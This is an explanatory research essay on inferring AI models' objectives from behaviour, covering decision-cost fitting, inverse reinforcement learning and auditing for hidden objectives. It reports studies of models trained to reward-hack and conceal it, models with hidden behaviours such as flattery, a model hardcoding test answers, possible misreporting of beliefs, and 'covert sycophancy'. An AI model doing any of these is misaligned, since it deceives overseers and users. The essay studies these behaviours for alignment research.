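Yamin and colleagues conclude that models often can't accurately describe the costs behind their decisions. All four models tended to exaggerate how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm. However, the prompts asked what the costs "should be", and the general version of the prompt presented the task as helping to design a decision support system. The models may have been recommending a norm that they don't follow themselves. A doctor might likewise sincerely say that missing an illness is ten times worse than a false alarm,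 then diagnose as if it were twice as bad. Either way, a hospital couldn't rely on the stated costs to predict the model's decisions.

### Changing the costs and changing the probabilities

If beliefs and costs are separate parts of a decision, we should be able to change one without changing the other. Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to use, then fitted costs to the new decisions. The fitted cost ratios usually moved towards the instructed values, but some fell short and others overshot. They moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 High and 25% for GPT-5 Minimal, and most often for DeepSeek R1.

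The researchers also tried to predict how much each instruction would help. They simulated an agent that had the model's stated probabilities and always chose the option with the lowest expected cost, then switched its costs from the fitted ones to the instructed ones. The predicted improvement correlated with the actual improvement at 0.56. When they instead switched the agent to the costs fitted after the instruction, the correlation rose to 0.91. This higher figure shows that a change in costs, with beliefs held fixed, describes the new decisions well, though it isn't a forecast because calculating it requires those decisions. It also shows that much of the error in the first prediction came from models adopting the instructed costs imperfectly.

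The effect of changing beliefs was harder to predict. The researchers gave the models a reference probability for each patient, calculated from the underlying data, and predicted the improvement by giving the simulated agent the same probabilities while keeping its costs fixed. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was −0.26, but it rose to 0.75 when they also refitted the costs. The models deferred less often after reading a probability, which the fit represents as a higher cost of deferring.

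Giving a model its own earlier estimate also changed its implied costs, so correcting the models' beliefs cannot be the whole explanation. If a model was already acting on that estimate, being given it again should not have changed its decisions. But GPT-5 High's decisions matched its fitted costs in 74.6% of cases without the estimate and 100% with it.

One explanation is the wording of the prompt, "Can you make a decision", which a model might read as asking whether it has enough information. It could answer no when given only the patient's symptoms, and yes when also given a probability. The statistical model doesn't include this reason for deferring, so it has to attribute the first answer to a low penalty for deferring. This may also be why the prediction failed. A simulated agent with a low penalty for deferring will often keep deferring whatever probabilities it receives, while the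 real model starts making diagnoses.

### Can researchers trust the stated probability?

Everything so far assumes that a model acts on the probability it states. Yamin and colleagues checked how sensitive their results were to this assumption. They added random noise that shifted the stated probabilities by about 10% on average, and the fitted cost ratios for the ordinary decision prompt typically changed by no more than 2.5%. Averaging five answers to each probability question changed the ratios by less than 2%. (*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* also averages five answers, each from a prompt that mentions no actions or payoffs.)

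The researchers also tried including the costs in the probability question. This should make no difference in theory, because the cost of missing an illness doesn't affect whether the patient has it. The ratio of c_FN to c_FP shifted by a median of 0.12 to 0.20 for three of the models, but by 0.59 for Llama. The researchers then tested how fully the probabilities from each version captured the information behind the decisions. The original question did better for every model except Llama, so they kept it for their main results.

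A systematic error in the stated probabilities would matter much more than random noise. Suppose a model starts diagnosing illness when its stated probability passes 20%. An observer would infer that it considers a missed illness four times as bad as a false alarm. But if the model acts on odds twice as high as those it states, its actual threshold is 33%, and it considers a missed illness only twice as bad. Neither averaging nor adding noise would reveal this error.

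*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping group, tested the assumption directly, using the same models and medical tasks. A model might give several patients the same 30% chance of illness, yet diagnose some as ill and others as healthy. If those it diagnoses as ill are in fact ill more often than the others, its decisions contain information that its stated probability left out. This happened in all 16 combinations of model and task.

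The stronger models' stated probabilities left out fairly little information. Knowing the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 5–6% for DeepSeek R1 and the two versions of GPT-5, compared with 15% for Llama. The models' decisions also generally moved in the right direction as their stated probabilities rose, and the only clear exception was Llama on the fever task.

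This test assumes that a given error is equally serious for every patient. If its seriousness could vary freely between patients, some set of values would fit any behaviour, and the researchers could learn nothing about beliefs. But the assumption excludes some sensible objectives. A doctor might consider missing heart disease worse in a patient of 30 than in a patient of 90, and could then appear to have beliefs that differ from the ones she states. Passing the test also doesn't prove honesty, because, as Yamin and colleagues point out, a sufficiently sophisticated model could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass.

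In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred a model's belief about each case from its answers to 16 questions rather than from a single answer. They used 500 cases in three settings: screening for kidney disease, a game of hidden roles called Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked for a probability in some questions and a decision in others, then treated the model's belief as a hidden number that should explain all 16 answers.

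Some of the questions expressed the same decision rule in different ways. A threshold of 33%, an instruction to treat false negatives as twice as bad as false positives, and a bet at 2:1 odds should all lead to the same choices. For highly capable models, a belief inferred from one group of answers ranked the remaining answers correctly about 80–95% of the time. Weaker models did much worse. Their answers to one way of asking were sometimes consistent with each other but not with their answers to another.

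Smolin and Wilder also found that stated probabilities were fairly good measures of this hidden belief, especially in highly capable models. This makes the method of Yamin and colleagues more credible for stronger models than for Llama 4 Scout. But beliefs shifted as the models reasoned, so a probability stated in a separate conversation may differ from the model's belief just before it decides.

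### Estimating mistakes along with preferences

Asking about beliefs doesn't help when a model knows the facts and still chooses badly, for example because it fails to think ahead. Axel Abels, Elias Fernández Domingos and Tom Lenaerts built their Preference-Behavior Model for such cases. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* applies it to three games in which a language model plays one to five rounds with a scripted partner. The prompt tells the language model exactly what rule the partner follows, so there is little need to guess what the language model believes.

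In the public goods game, each player receives 10 tokens a round and decides how many to contribute. A contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor but also benefits the partner, so the pair usually gains overall. In the collective-risk game, if the players together contribute too little, they may lose part of what they kept. In the common-pool game, both players draw on a shared resource that regrows but collapses if they take too much. Choices in all three games also affect an environmental score, which earns no tokens.

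The researchers describe the model's preferences with four numbers. Three are the weights it places on tokens, on the gap between the players' earnings, and on the environment. The fourth is the share of the weight on tokens that goes to the partner's earnings rather than the model's own. The researchers also estimate five numbers that describe how the model departs from perfect play: its precision, its tendency to repeat itself, its rate of random lapses, how much it discounts later rounds, and how often it considers only the current round.

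A public goods game shows how these can be told apart. Each contributed token returns 0.6 to the contributor and gives 0.7 to the partner, and the partner copies whatever the model did in the previous round. For simplicity, assume the model's objective depends only on tokens. When the model contributes a token, it loses 0.4 now and gains 0.7 in the next round. A selfish model that plans ahead will contribute in every round except the last, while a selfish model that considers only the current round will never contribute. A model that plans ahead and puts more than about 36% of its weight on the partner's earnings will contribute in every round, including the last.

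These patterns can still overlap. A selfish model with a strong habit of repeating its previous action may also contribute in the last round and so look generous. One-round games can reveal its selfishness, because there is no earlier action to repeat. A selfish model that values next round's tokens at less than 57% of this round's will never contribute, just like one that ignores the next round. To separate as many of these explanations as possible, the researchers varied the number of rounds, the payoffs and the partner's rule across 500 scenarios per game. They ran 100 of those scenarios ten times each to measure how much the choices varied by chance.

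The fitted model combines the five kinds of mistake into one probability for each action. For example, suppose an AI system would contribute four tokens 60% of the time when planning ahead, and 10% of the time when considering only the current round. If it considers only the current round in a quarter of its decisions, it would contribute four tokens 47.5% of the time on average. If it also lapses in 11% of its decisions, and a lapse is equally likely to produce any of the eleven possible contributions, lapses add 1% to the probability of each contribution. The final probability of contributing four tokens is then 0.89 × 47.5% + 1%, or about 43%.

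### Testing the Preference-Behavior Model

Abels and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. They gave the models instructions for 24 preference profiles, such as caring only about one's own earnings, balancing equality against the environment, or preferring large gaps between the players. One profile was to care about none of these things. In a control condition, they gave no instructions about preferences.

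The inferred preferences broadly followed the instructions, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 in the three games. Finer distinctions were less reliable. The average estimated weight on tokens was 0.47 for profiles with an intended weight of one third and 0.48 for those with an intended weight of one half. The profile intended to value only the environment had an average estimated environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk game but 0.42 in the common-pool game.

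The researchers then fitted the model to some scenarios and used it to predict choices in others. The model generally predicted better than a perfect planner with the instructed preferences. Part of this advantage is easy to obtain, because a perfect planner gives almost no probability to any action except the best one and so predicts very badly whenever the language model deviates. Compared with a fairer baseline that keeps the instructed preferences but still fits the five kinds of mistake, the full model's advantage was smaller but statistically significant in all three games on all six measures of prediction. Fitting the preferences while assuming almost perfect play also gave worse predictions on most measures, so fitting the preferences and fitting the mistakes both help.

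Abels and colleagues also gave the language models fifteen tests with direct questions about trade-offs, ten of them established instruments from economics and psychology. Without preference instructions, all three language models valued their own and another person's earnings about equally in these tests. In the games, they gave almost no weight to the partner's earnings. Poor planning can't fully explain the difference, because even in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, the language models earned more for themselves than expected from their test answers. But a language model might give less weight to the earnings of a partner that follows an announced rule than to those of the recipient in a questionnaire. Its preferences would then depend on who benefits rather than being inconsistent.

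A fit from one game was more useful for predicting play in another. Without any adjustment, it usually predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as a perfect planner with the instructed preferences. Fits from the collective-risk game best predicted play in the other two. However, the researchers transferred the estimated mistakes along with the estimated preferences, so this success could partly reflect stable habits of play. The language models had also received the same preference instructions in both games, which would make their choices more alike.

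### Aims and errors that the researchers didn't list

For the medical decisions, Yamin and colleagues allowed only three costs and attributed everything else to random noise. If a developer had trained a model to avoid giving medical advice, its cost for deferring would appear low. The fitted costs might describe its decisions very well, but they would be a poor guide to its behaviour on a task it didn't treat as giving medical advice.

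The Preference-Behavior Model covers more kinds of error, but it still doesn't include a language model misreading the payoff rule. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't uniquely separate preferences from decision-making. They also warn that with unfamiliar partners, a model's wrong expectations about the other player could be mistaken for preferences.

The researchers must also decide how plausible each error is before they see any choices. Abels and colleagues assume that good planning and few lapses are more likely than poor planning and many lapses. A low contribution can come from short-sightedness or from indifference to the partner. When the choices fit both explanations equally well, this assumption makes indifference the more likely explanation.

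## Why behaviour alone does not settle the objective

Like Abels and colleagues in their games, almost anyone who tries to infer an objective from behaviour needs prior assumptions. Researchers have studied this need most precisely in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from sequences of actions.

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns as much of a given reward as possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the inverse problem formally in 2000. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two uses for it. An engineer who wants a robot to copy a demonstration can use any reward function that produces good copies, but someone who wants to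 know what the demonstrator is trying to achieve needs the demonstrator's actual reward function.

### The formal problem

The agent acts in a Markov decision process, which has a set of states and a set of actions. If the agent takes action a in state s, the transition function τ gives the probability of each possible next state s′. The reward for that move is R(s, a, s′). A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a sequence of moves has the return

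G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. The observer knows the environment and the policy and has to find the reward function R.

Suppose a cleaning robot in a hall can go straight to its dock, which earns a reward of 6, or go through the kitchen. Entering the kitchen earns 0, and moving from the kitchen to the dock earns 10. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the kitchen route has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so an optimal robot takes it. An observer who sees only the route has to infer these rewards from it.

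The observer needs a behavioural model, which is a rule for what an agent with a given reward function would do. Ng and Russell assumed that the agent's policy is optimal. Under that assumption, a reward of zero for every move is consistent with any behaviour, because every policy then has a return of zero and is therefore optimal. Early algorithms avoided this answer by choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. That preference is sensible, but it comes from the algorithm's designer rather than from the behaviour.

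Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, assumes instead that the agent chooses noisily, taking each route with probability proportional to e^G. It is named for this distribution, which has the highest entropy, meaning it is the most random, of all those with the same average return. With returns of 9 and 6, the robot would take the kitchen route about 95% of the time. With rewards of zero, it would take each route half the time, so a robot that clearly favours the kitchen can't have a reward of zero. The closely related Boltzmann-rational model applies the same kind of formula to each action, with a parameter β that sets how reliably the agent picks the best one.

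### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Other ambiguities are harder to remove. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the optimal route unchanged. For example, doubling the rewards changes the robot's returns from 9 and 6 to 18 and 12, but the same route still has the higher return.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping always preserves the optimal policies. The shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to each state, with zero for states where the task ends, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move. Along any route, what the agent gains by arriving in a state cancels what it loses by leaving. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and it is the same for every route because s₀ is the starting state.

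For example, if Φ is 10 for the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, entering the kitchen now earns 9, and going from there to the dock earns 0. The returns are still 9 for the kitchen route and 6 for the direct route. But the robot now gains by reaching the kitchen, rather than by going from the kitchen to the dock as it did under the original rewards.

The original and reshaped rewards lead to different behaviour if the robot discounts future rewards more heavily. If γ falls to 0.5 and both sets of rewards stay the same, the kitchen route is worth only 5 under the original rewards, so the robot goes straight to the dock. Under the reshaped rewards, the kitchen route is still worth 9, so the robot still takes it.

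*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly which reward functions remain possible when the observer has unlimited data. If the observer knows every optimal action, any reward function with those same optimal actions remains possible. An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more. If it is Boltzmann-rational and the observer knows β, the frequency of each mistake shows how much worse that action is. This determines the scale of the rewards, but leaves shaping and one other ambiguity unresolved.

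When an action's result is uncertain, different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a delivery robot can take the stairs, for a reward of 4, or a faulty lift that is equally likely to stop at the laboratory or the storeroom. If the laboratory is worth 10 and the storeroom 0, the lift is worth 5 on average, so the robot takes it. The robot also takes the lift if the storeroom is worth 10 and the laboratory 0. Once an engineer repairs the lift so that it always stops at the laboratory, the robot with the first reward function will keep using it, but the robot with the second will take the stairs.

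Skalse and colleagues prove that when transition probabilities change, behaviour from before the change can leave the expected reward for the affected actions completely undetermined. This assumes that rewards can depend on where an action leads, as they do in the lift example. The remedy is to observe the agent in more than one environment. Watching the robot after the repair would immediately show which room it values.

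### One policy, three planners

These results all assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann dropped that assumption. They model an agent as a pair (p, R), where the planner p maps the reward function R to the agent's policy π, so p(R) = π. They also assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible state, which is all that behaviour could reveal.

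Even then, any reward function fits any policy π, because it can be paired with a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three planner-reward pairs that fit equally well, and the cleaning robot's trip through the kitchen illustrates them.

One pair has a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the robot actually does and 0 for anything else. On this account, the robot is perfectly rational. Another pair has a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the negative of the first reward function. On this account, the robot fails at everything it tries to do. The remaining pair has a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that outputs the robot's policy whatever the reward, so the robot has no aims at all.

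The three pairs predict the same behaviour for the robot as it is now, but different behaviour if a developer were to replace its planner with a perfect one and leave its reward function alone. The rational robot would carry on as before. The perverse robot would succeed in avoiding the kitchen. The robot with no aims could do anything, because every action would be equally good.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

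When many theories fit the data, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how complex a pair is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

If a pair fits, running its planner on its reward function produces the policy, so the shortest program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. But the programs for the three strange pairs are hardly longer than that minimum. Given the policy, a programmer can write each pair with a few extra lines, because a reward of zero needs almost no code and the other two reward functions only check whether an action matches the policy.

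A pair that captures what people would recognise as someone's aims and weaknesses probably needs more information. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, changes how much that person will pay for something. The planner would have to specify how strong the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. This pair therefore seems to contain information that is not in the policy.

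This step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with qualitative arguments, but their conclusion does not depend heavily on it. Even if the shortest program for the policy worked by running the agent's true planner on its true reward function, the true pair would only match the strange pairs in simplicity. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function would also add almost nothing to the pair's length, so simplicity can't distinguish an agent's aims from their exact opposite.

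A more serious reservation is that program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the intended pair is a single character. The argument therefore needs a reasonable language, in which basic operations such as finding the largest number in a list are short, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". According to Armstrong and Mindermann, measuring simplicity by running time as well as length still doesn't single out the intended pair, because versions of the strange pairs also run quickly.

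Here the observer already knows what the agent would do in every environment, so the usual remedy of observing it in more of them doesn't work. To infer the objective, the observer needs a normative assumption about which rewards are plausible or what competent planning looks like.

### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

In practice, observers assume a planner and hope it is accurate enough. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines what happens when an agent follows one behavioural model and the observer assumes another.

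If an observer assumes that the agent is optimal, and that assumption is wrong in any way, the inferred reward function may be unsuitable. Assuming Boltzmann-rationality is safer, because the inferred reward function will have the right optimal policies as long as the agent takes the best actions most often and every other action at least occasionally. To rank all policies correctly, the observer needs to be right about everything except the Boltzmann parameter β. None of the standard models guarantees even the right optimal policies if the observer is wrong about the discount rate or the transition probabilities.

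The discount rate matters so much because it compounds. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a larger reward 50 steps later. An observer who assumes γ is 0.99 will infer that the later reward is about 1.7, while one who assumes 0.95 will infer that it is about 13.

Skalse and Abate's 2022 results require the inferred reward function to have exactly the right optimal policies or ranking of policies. They expected that a nearly correct discount rate would give roughly the right policies, but left this for later work. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they conclude that very mild errors in the behavioural model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward function.

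Repeated mistakes are especially misleading. Suppose someone slightly prefers going straight home, but gives in to temptation and buys a doughnut whenever they pass the bakery. If going home is better by one unit and β is 1, the Boltzmann model predicts they will buy a doughnut on 27% of evenings. It gives thirty doughnuts in thirty evenings a probability of less than one in 10¹⁶. An observer who uses this model will therefore conclude that the person strongly prefers the doughnut.

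Most of these results concern what can go wrong, but better models of the planner do help. Skalse and Abate describe experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2021) using planners with biases from behavioural psychology. Wrong assumptions about the planner made the inferred rewards very inaccurate, but the inferences improved as the assumptions became more accurate. This supports estimating preferences and errors together, as Abels and colleagues did.

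### Was Kasparov trying to lose?

Stuart Russell questioned whether Armstrong and Mindermann's result matters in practice. In 1997, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against IBM's computer Deep Blue. In principle, his moves fit the theory that he was trying to lose but was so bad at it that he won. Russell argued that taking this theory seriously would be ridiculous.

Armstrong agreed about Kasparov but disagreed about the lesson. In *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*, he recalls playing chess against his young daughter and trying to lose, to give her some confidence. Sometimes he won anyway because she missed the trick he had left for her. An observer can tell Kasparov's case from this one because Kasparov was playing in public for $700,000. But the observer has to know already that people want $700,000 and don't feel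 the same way about Monopoly money, because the moves don't contain this information.

Russell's example shows that people can often make these judgements reliably, but not that they make them from behaviour alone, so it is compatible with the theorem. The practical question is how a machine could acquire the background knowledge that people use.

Armstrong suggests that language models have already absorbed it from human writing. He gave GPT-3, a now outdated model, two versions of a story in which Kasparov makes the same suboptimal queen move, and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. GPT-3 answered that he definitely did when the opponent was Deep Blue, but that he probably cared more about encouraging his opponent when she was his young daughter, whom he hoped to interest in chess.

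A reader who repeated the test got similar answers from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on human feedback, but a wide range of unhelpful answers from the original GPT-3. The assumptions may therefore depend on decisions made in training, such as whose feedback OpenAI used. Another commenter pointed out that written descriptions of people's goals are often incomplete. Armstrong adds that a model could write fluently about human flourishing without meaning what we mean by it.

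The suggestion is also more promising for people than for AI systems. Text contains many stories about parents who let their children win, but much less about systems that favour whichever option is labelled "A". An observer who relies on human examples may mistake that habit for a preference.

### The principle of charity

Philosophers had already faced a version of this problem in the theory of interpretation. In the 1970s, Donald Davidson asked how someone could begin to understand an unknown language. If a speaker says the same sentence whenever it rains, the sentence probably means "it's raining". But it could mean "it's dry" if the speaker is always wrong about the weather. Davidson's answer, the principle of charity, was to interpret people so that most of their beliefs are true and consistent by the interpreter's own standards.

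This works the same way as assuming a competent planner. The interpreter can't observe meaning and belief separately, and the robot's observer can't observe rewards and planning separately, so each holds one fixed to infer the other.

David Lewis applied charity to desires as well as beliefs. He imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis proposed, roughly, that we should attribute to Karl the beliefs and desires that someone with his history ought to have. This rules out explaining Karl's behaviour by a basic desire for a saucer of mud, even if we could make the explanation fit by also attributing strange enough beliefs to him.

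Davidson thought that we cannot interpret anyone without charity, because we would have no reason to think that a creature had beliefs if it seemed wrong about almost everything. Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions are more modest, since an observer adopts them to choose between explanations and they could turn out to be false.

For AI systems, the modest view is safer. Interpreting Karl charitably is reasonable because he resembles his interpreter, but a developer who suspects that a model has acquired a harmful objective can't start by assuming it has the objectives it should have.

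### What developers can see that other observers can't

Lewis allowed the interpreter to use every physical fact about Karl, not only his behaviour. No one has nearly that much information about a person, but developers have much of it about their own AI systems.

Researchers can erase a system's memory of a conversation and repeat it thousands of times, changing one detail each time. This gives them a far more precise estimate of the policy than anyone could get for a person. They can also vary the environment to distinguish objectives like those of the two delivery robots. These tests don't help them choose between planners, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem holds even when the observer knows the policy completely.

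Developers also know how they trained the system. One commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that the missing information might be facts about an agent's origin instead of normative assumptions. If we know that natural selection produced an animal, we can expect its aims to correlate with reproductive success and its decisions to be fairly efficient in its usual environment. Similarly, a record of what a developer rewarded makes some objectives much more plausible than others. But inferring what the system learned from what training rewarded still requires an assumption. Evolution, for example, selected for reproductive success but produced animals that pursue food and sex rather than reproductive success itself.

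Internal activity can help us choose between planners. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player called Alice, who has an excellent hand and decides to call, which means matching Bob's bet and comparing cards. She may want his money. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and may believe from his confident manner that he has the better hand. Both explanations predict that she will call. But if we could read Alice's decision procedure, we might find either that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above 50%, or that it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below 50%.

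This works only if we know what each part of the procedure represents. A programmer might name a variable "chance of winning", but a neural network's internal activity has no such labels. Researchers have to work out what the activity represents, usually by checking which inputs and outputs go with it. This brings back some of the uncertainty of inferring an objective from behaviour.

### Recovering what training rewarded

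*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) uses knowledge of training directly. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a separate network that scores its answers. The scores are available, but what they measure may be unclear. The paper's method, Obj-Disco, tries to express the scores as a weighted combination of a few objectives in plain English, such as "increase response length and verbosity".

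Obj-Disco uses checkpoints, which are copies of the model that developers save during training. It finds prompts where the current list of objectives predicts the scores badly, and shows another language model how the answers to those prompts changed from one checkpoint to the next. That language model proposes new objectives, and Obj-Disco selects the one that most improves the predictions. It adds the objective to the list if a panel of language models can score answers consistently from its description and those scores follow a simple trend during training. Then it repeats the process.

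To test a list of discovered objectives, the researchers trained a new model on it and scored that model with the original reward model. The new model consistently achieved more than 90% of the score of a model trained on the original rewards. But the researchers did not subtract the untrained model's score, so it is hard to tell how much of the 90% came from the discovered objectives. A high score also doesn't show that the list is correct, because different rewards can lead to the same behaviour, a general problem in inverse reinforcement learning.

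The most useful test involved a publicly available reward model for helpfulness. Obj-Disco found that it also encouraged harmful behaviour, such as discussing illegal or unethical acts more permissively. Obj-Disco listed at least one such objective in 58.8% of 34 trials. Asking a language model to propose objectives from a random sample of answers never found one, while a list of 15 objectives that the researchers had written in advance did so in 44.1% of trials. Obj-Disco found the problem in three of four trials when it used all the checkpoints and in one of four when it used only the first and last, but four trials are too few to be sure that the extra checkpoints helped.

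People had difficulty identifying an objective even from examples chosen to illustrate it. Participants who saw examples selected by Obj-Disco picked the right objective from four options 39.9% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

Obj-Disco narrows down what the training process encouraged, which an outside observer could only guess. But the model may have learned something else that earned a high score during training. A model that gives longer answers because the reward model scores them higher may have learned to aim for length itself, thoroughness, or whatever it expects a grader to like. These objectives would lead to the same answers in training but could lead to different ones elsewhere.

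### Searching for an objective that someone put there

To test whether investigators can identify a model's objective, researchers need a model whose objective they already know. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking (getting high scores in ways its developers didn't intend) and then trained it to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

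This was encouraging, but it concerned a single model, and human teams can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used 56 models and an AI investigator. The researchers made each model by training Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and others from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

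Using only ordinary conversation, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another language model to write many text openings, which the target model then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools for examining internal activity helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. One tool meant to make models more honest led them to admit to problems they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on false leads.

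Sometimes the investigator had the evidence but failed to interpret it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced the expected answers to the tests. Its internal activity pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of testing for this kind of cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that how a tool is set up for the investigator matters as much as the technique behind it, but add that this may change as investigators become more capable.

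The average success rate was 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confession. On these models, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Models that acquire an objective during ordinary training may be harder still, because, as Sheshadri and colleagues note, narrow training like theirs tends to leave clear traces inside a model.

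AuditBench also mostly tests whether an investigator can describe a behaviour, which is easier than explaining it. An investigator that reports "this model flatters users" succeeds whether the model's objective is to flatter, to win approval or to keep the conversation going. Sheshadri and colleagues could mark the investigators' guesses only because they had chosen the behaviours themselves. Investigators have no answer key for a model that no one has deliberately altered, so they have to test an inferred objective by using it to predict what the model will do in situations they have not yet examined.

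## Whether inferred objectives predict behaviour elsewhere

Calling an inferred objective an objective is justified if it predicts the system's choices outside the settings used to infer it. Suppose a model's answers to paired questions rank saving pandas above saving cockroaches. If the ranking predicts only the answers to more paired questions, it describes how the model answers such questions. If the model also steers donors towards panda charities, or writes better when pandas will benefit, we have more reason to say that its choices tend to help pandas.

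Mazeika and colleagues tested their fit on held-out pairs, but this is only a weak test of whether inferred objectives predict behaviour elsewhere, because the held-out questions have the same form as those used for fitting. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, preferences fitted to questionnaires did not fully predict the final rounds of the games, and the mismatch was most consistent for the models' own earnings.

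### From principles to described situations

Moving from a general question to a specific case is a small change of setting. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compare the principles language models state in response to general prompts with the decisions they make in detailed scenarios. They call the principles "stated preferences" and the decisions "revealed preferences". A general prompt might be "Is it acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five?", while the scenario puts the model in control of a trolley heading towards five people.

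Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that the trolley problem is hypothetical too, because the model probably doesn't think it faces a real choice. That makes both answers stated preferences. A mismatch between them would still matter to a developer, because it would mean the principles a model endorses are a poor guide to how it decides cases. Shen, Clark and Mitra's *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) made a similar comparison and, according to Wang and colleagues, found a substantial gap between models' stated values and their actions.

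Some of these gaps may arise because researchers measured something too general, rather than because the model has no stable preference. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* points out that earlier studies relied on broad personality traits, which predict specific behaviour only weakly even in people. Asking someone whether she intends to file her tax return on time, for example, tells us more about whether she will than asking whether she is conscientious.

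### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang and colleagues tested 20 models from ten providers. Each model saw two tasks and wrote "A" or "B" on the first line of its response. It then had to start the task it picked, so that its choice had consequences.

They randomised which option came first and added a position term, α, to the Bradley-Terry model:

log odds of choosing A = u(A) − u(B) + α.

They report the results in Elo points, a scale from chess on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Some position effects were very large. On occupational tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by 964 points, so it would pick the first of two equally attractive tasks at odds of about 257 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second option by 639 points, or about 40 to 1. The extra term removes the average effect of position, but a choice made at such odds contains little information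 about the tasks. Models that could reason before answering had much smaller biases on average.

In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, with twice as many items in the longer version. The tedious tasks were converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals. The creative tasks were writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms. The researchers estimated how often each model chose the shorter version across a range of output lengths, then subtracted the average for creative tasks from the average for tedious ones. A model that chose the shorter version 80% of the time for tedious tasks and 50% for creative ones would have a gap of 0.3.

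Models generally avoided length more when the work was tedious, and this difference was larger in models that scored higher on a general index of capability. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reasoned. It was 0.58 among the nine that did not reason, which is not statistically significant with so few models.

In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. The researchers took 180 questions from Quora, in nine categories, and added 20 "leisure" questions. To make these, they let the models write about anything they liked, then had a language model invent questions that would lead to similar writing. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to every other category. Requests to explain a concept or fix a problem came next, while requests for recommendations and ethical judgements ranked low for all 20 models. The gap between a model's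 favourite and least favourite category was typically more than 600 points. At a gap of 600, a model would choose the favourite 97% of the time.

The leisure result is a modest test of transfer, because what models wrote freely predicted which questions they would choose. But the leisure questions were the only ones in this experiment that a language model had written. The researchers told it to imitate real Quora users, but the models could still have preferred these questions partly for their phrasing.

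Wang and colleagues also estimated the effects of particular features, using a larger set of questions and each model's own labels. A question whose honest answer would be unwelcome scored 310 points lower than an otherwise similar one, so a model would choose it over the other only about 14% of the time. Explicit obscenity lowered a question's score by 463 points, while allowing a very helpful answer raised it by 204. The researchers call the avoidance of unwelcome truths "covert sycophancy" because the model avoids questions that call for honesty, without flattering anyone.

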